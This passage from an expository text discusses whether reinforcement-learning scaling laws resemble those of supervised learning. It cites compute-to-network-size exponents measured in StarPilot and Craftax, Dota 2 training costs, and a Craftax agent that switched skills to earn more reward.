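The best argument for a close resemblance is that many apparent differences may come from poor measurement. Older estimates of how fast the best network size grows with compute vary widely, but Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful experiments might find the same exponent, about 0.5, everywhere. Ten times the compute would then always call for a network about three times larger. Zheng and colleagues, who tuned their settings for each budget, measured 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. Value-based agents also looked fundamentally different until researchers learned to train them with large networks.

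The best argument against a resemblance is that a shared exponent doesn't determine how much compute a new task needs. Hilton and colleagues found that Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as digit labelling at the same network size, whereas the corresponding difference between small images and language was only about 20-fold. The curve can also bend unexpectedly. In Craftax, a small network did better than a large one over one range of compute budgets, but worse with less or more compute.

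Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agent stopped fighting enemies once it learned to enter the dungeon, where it could earn more. Since it replaced one skill with another, it didn't need a larger network, and the small one got more practice from the same compute. A classifier can't switch skills this way because its training examples stay the same. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law can cover every environment, which seems justified while the evidence comes from a few games and simulated robots.
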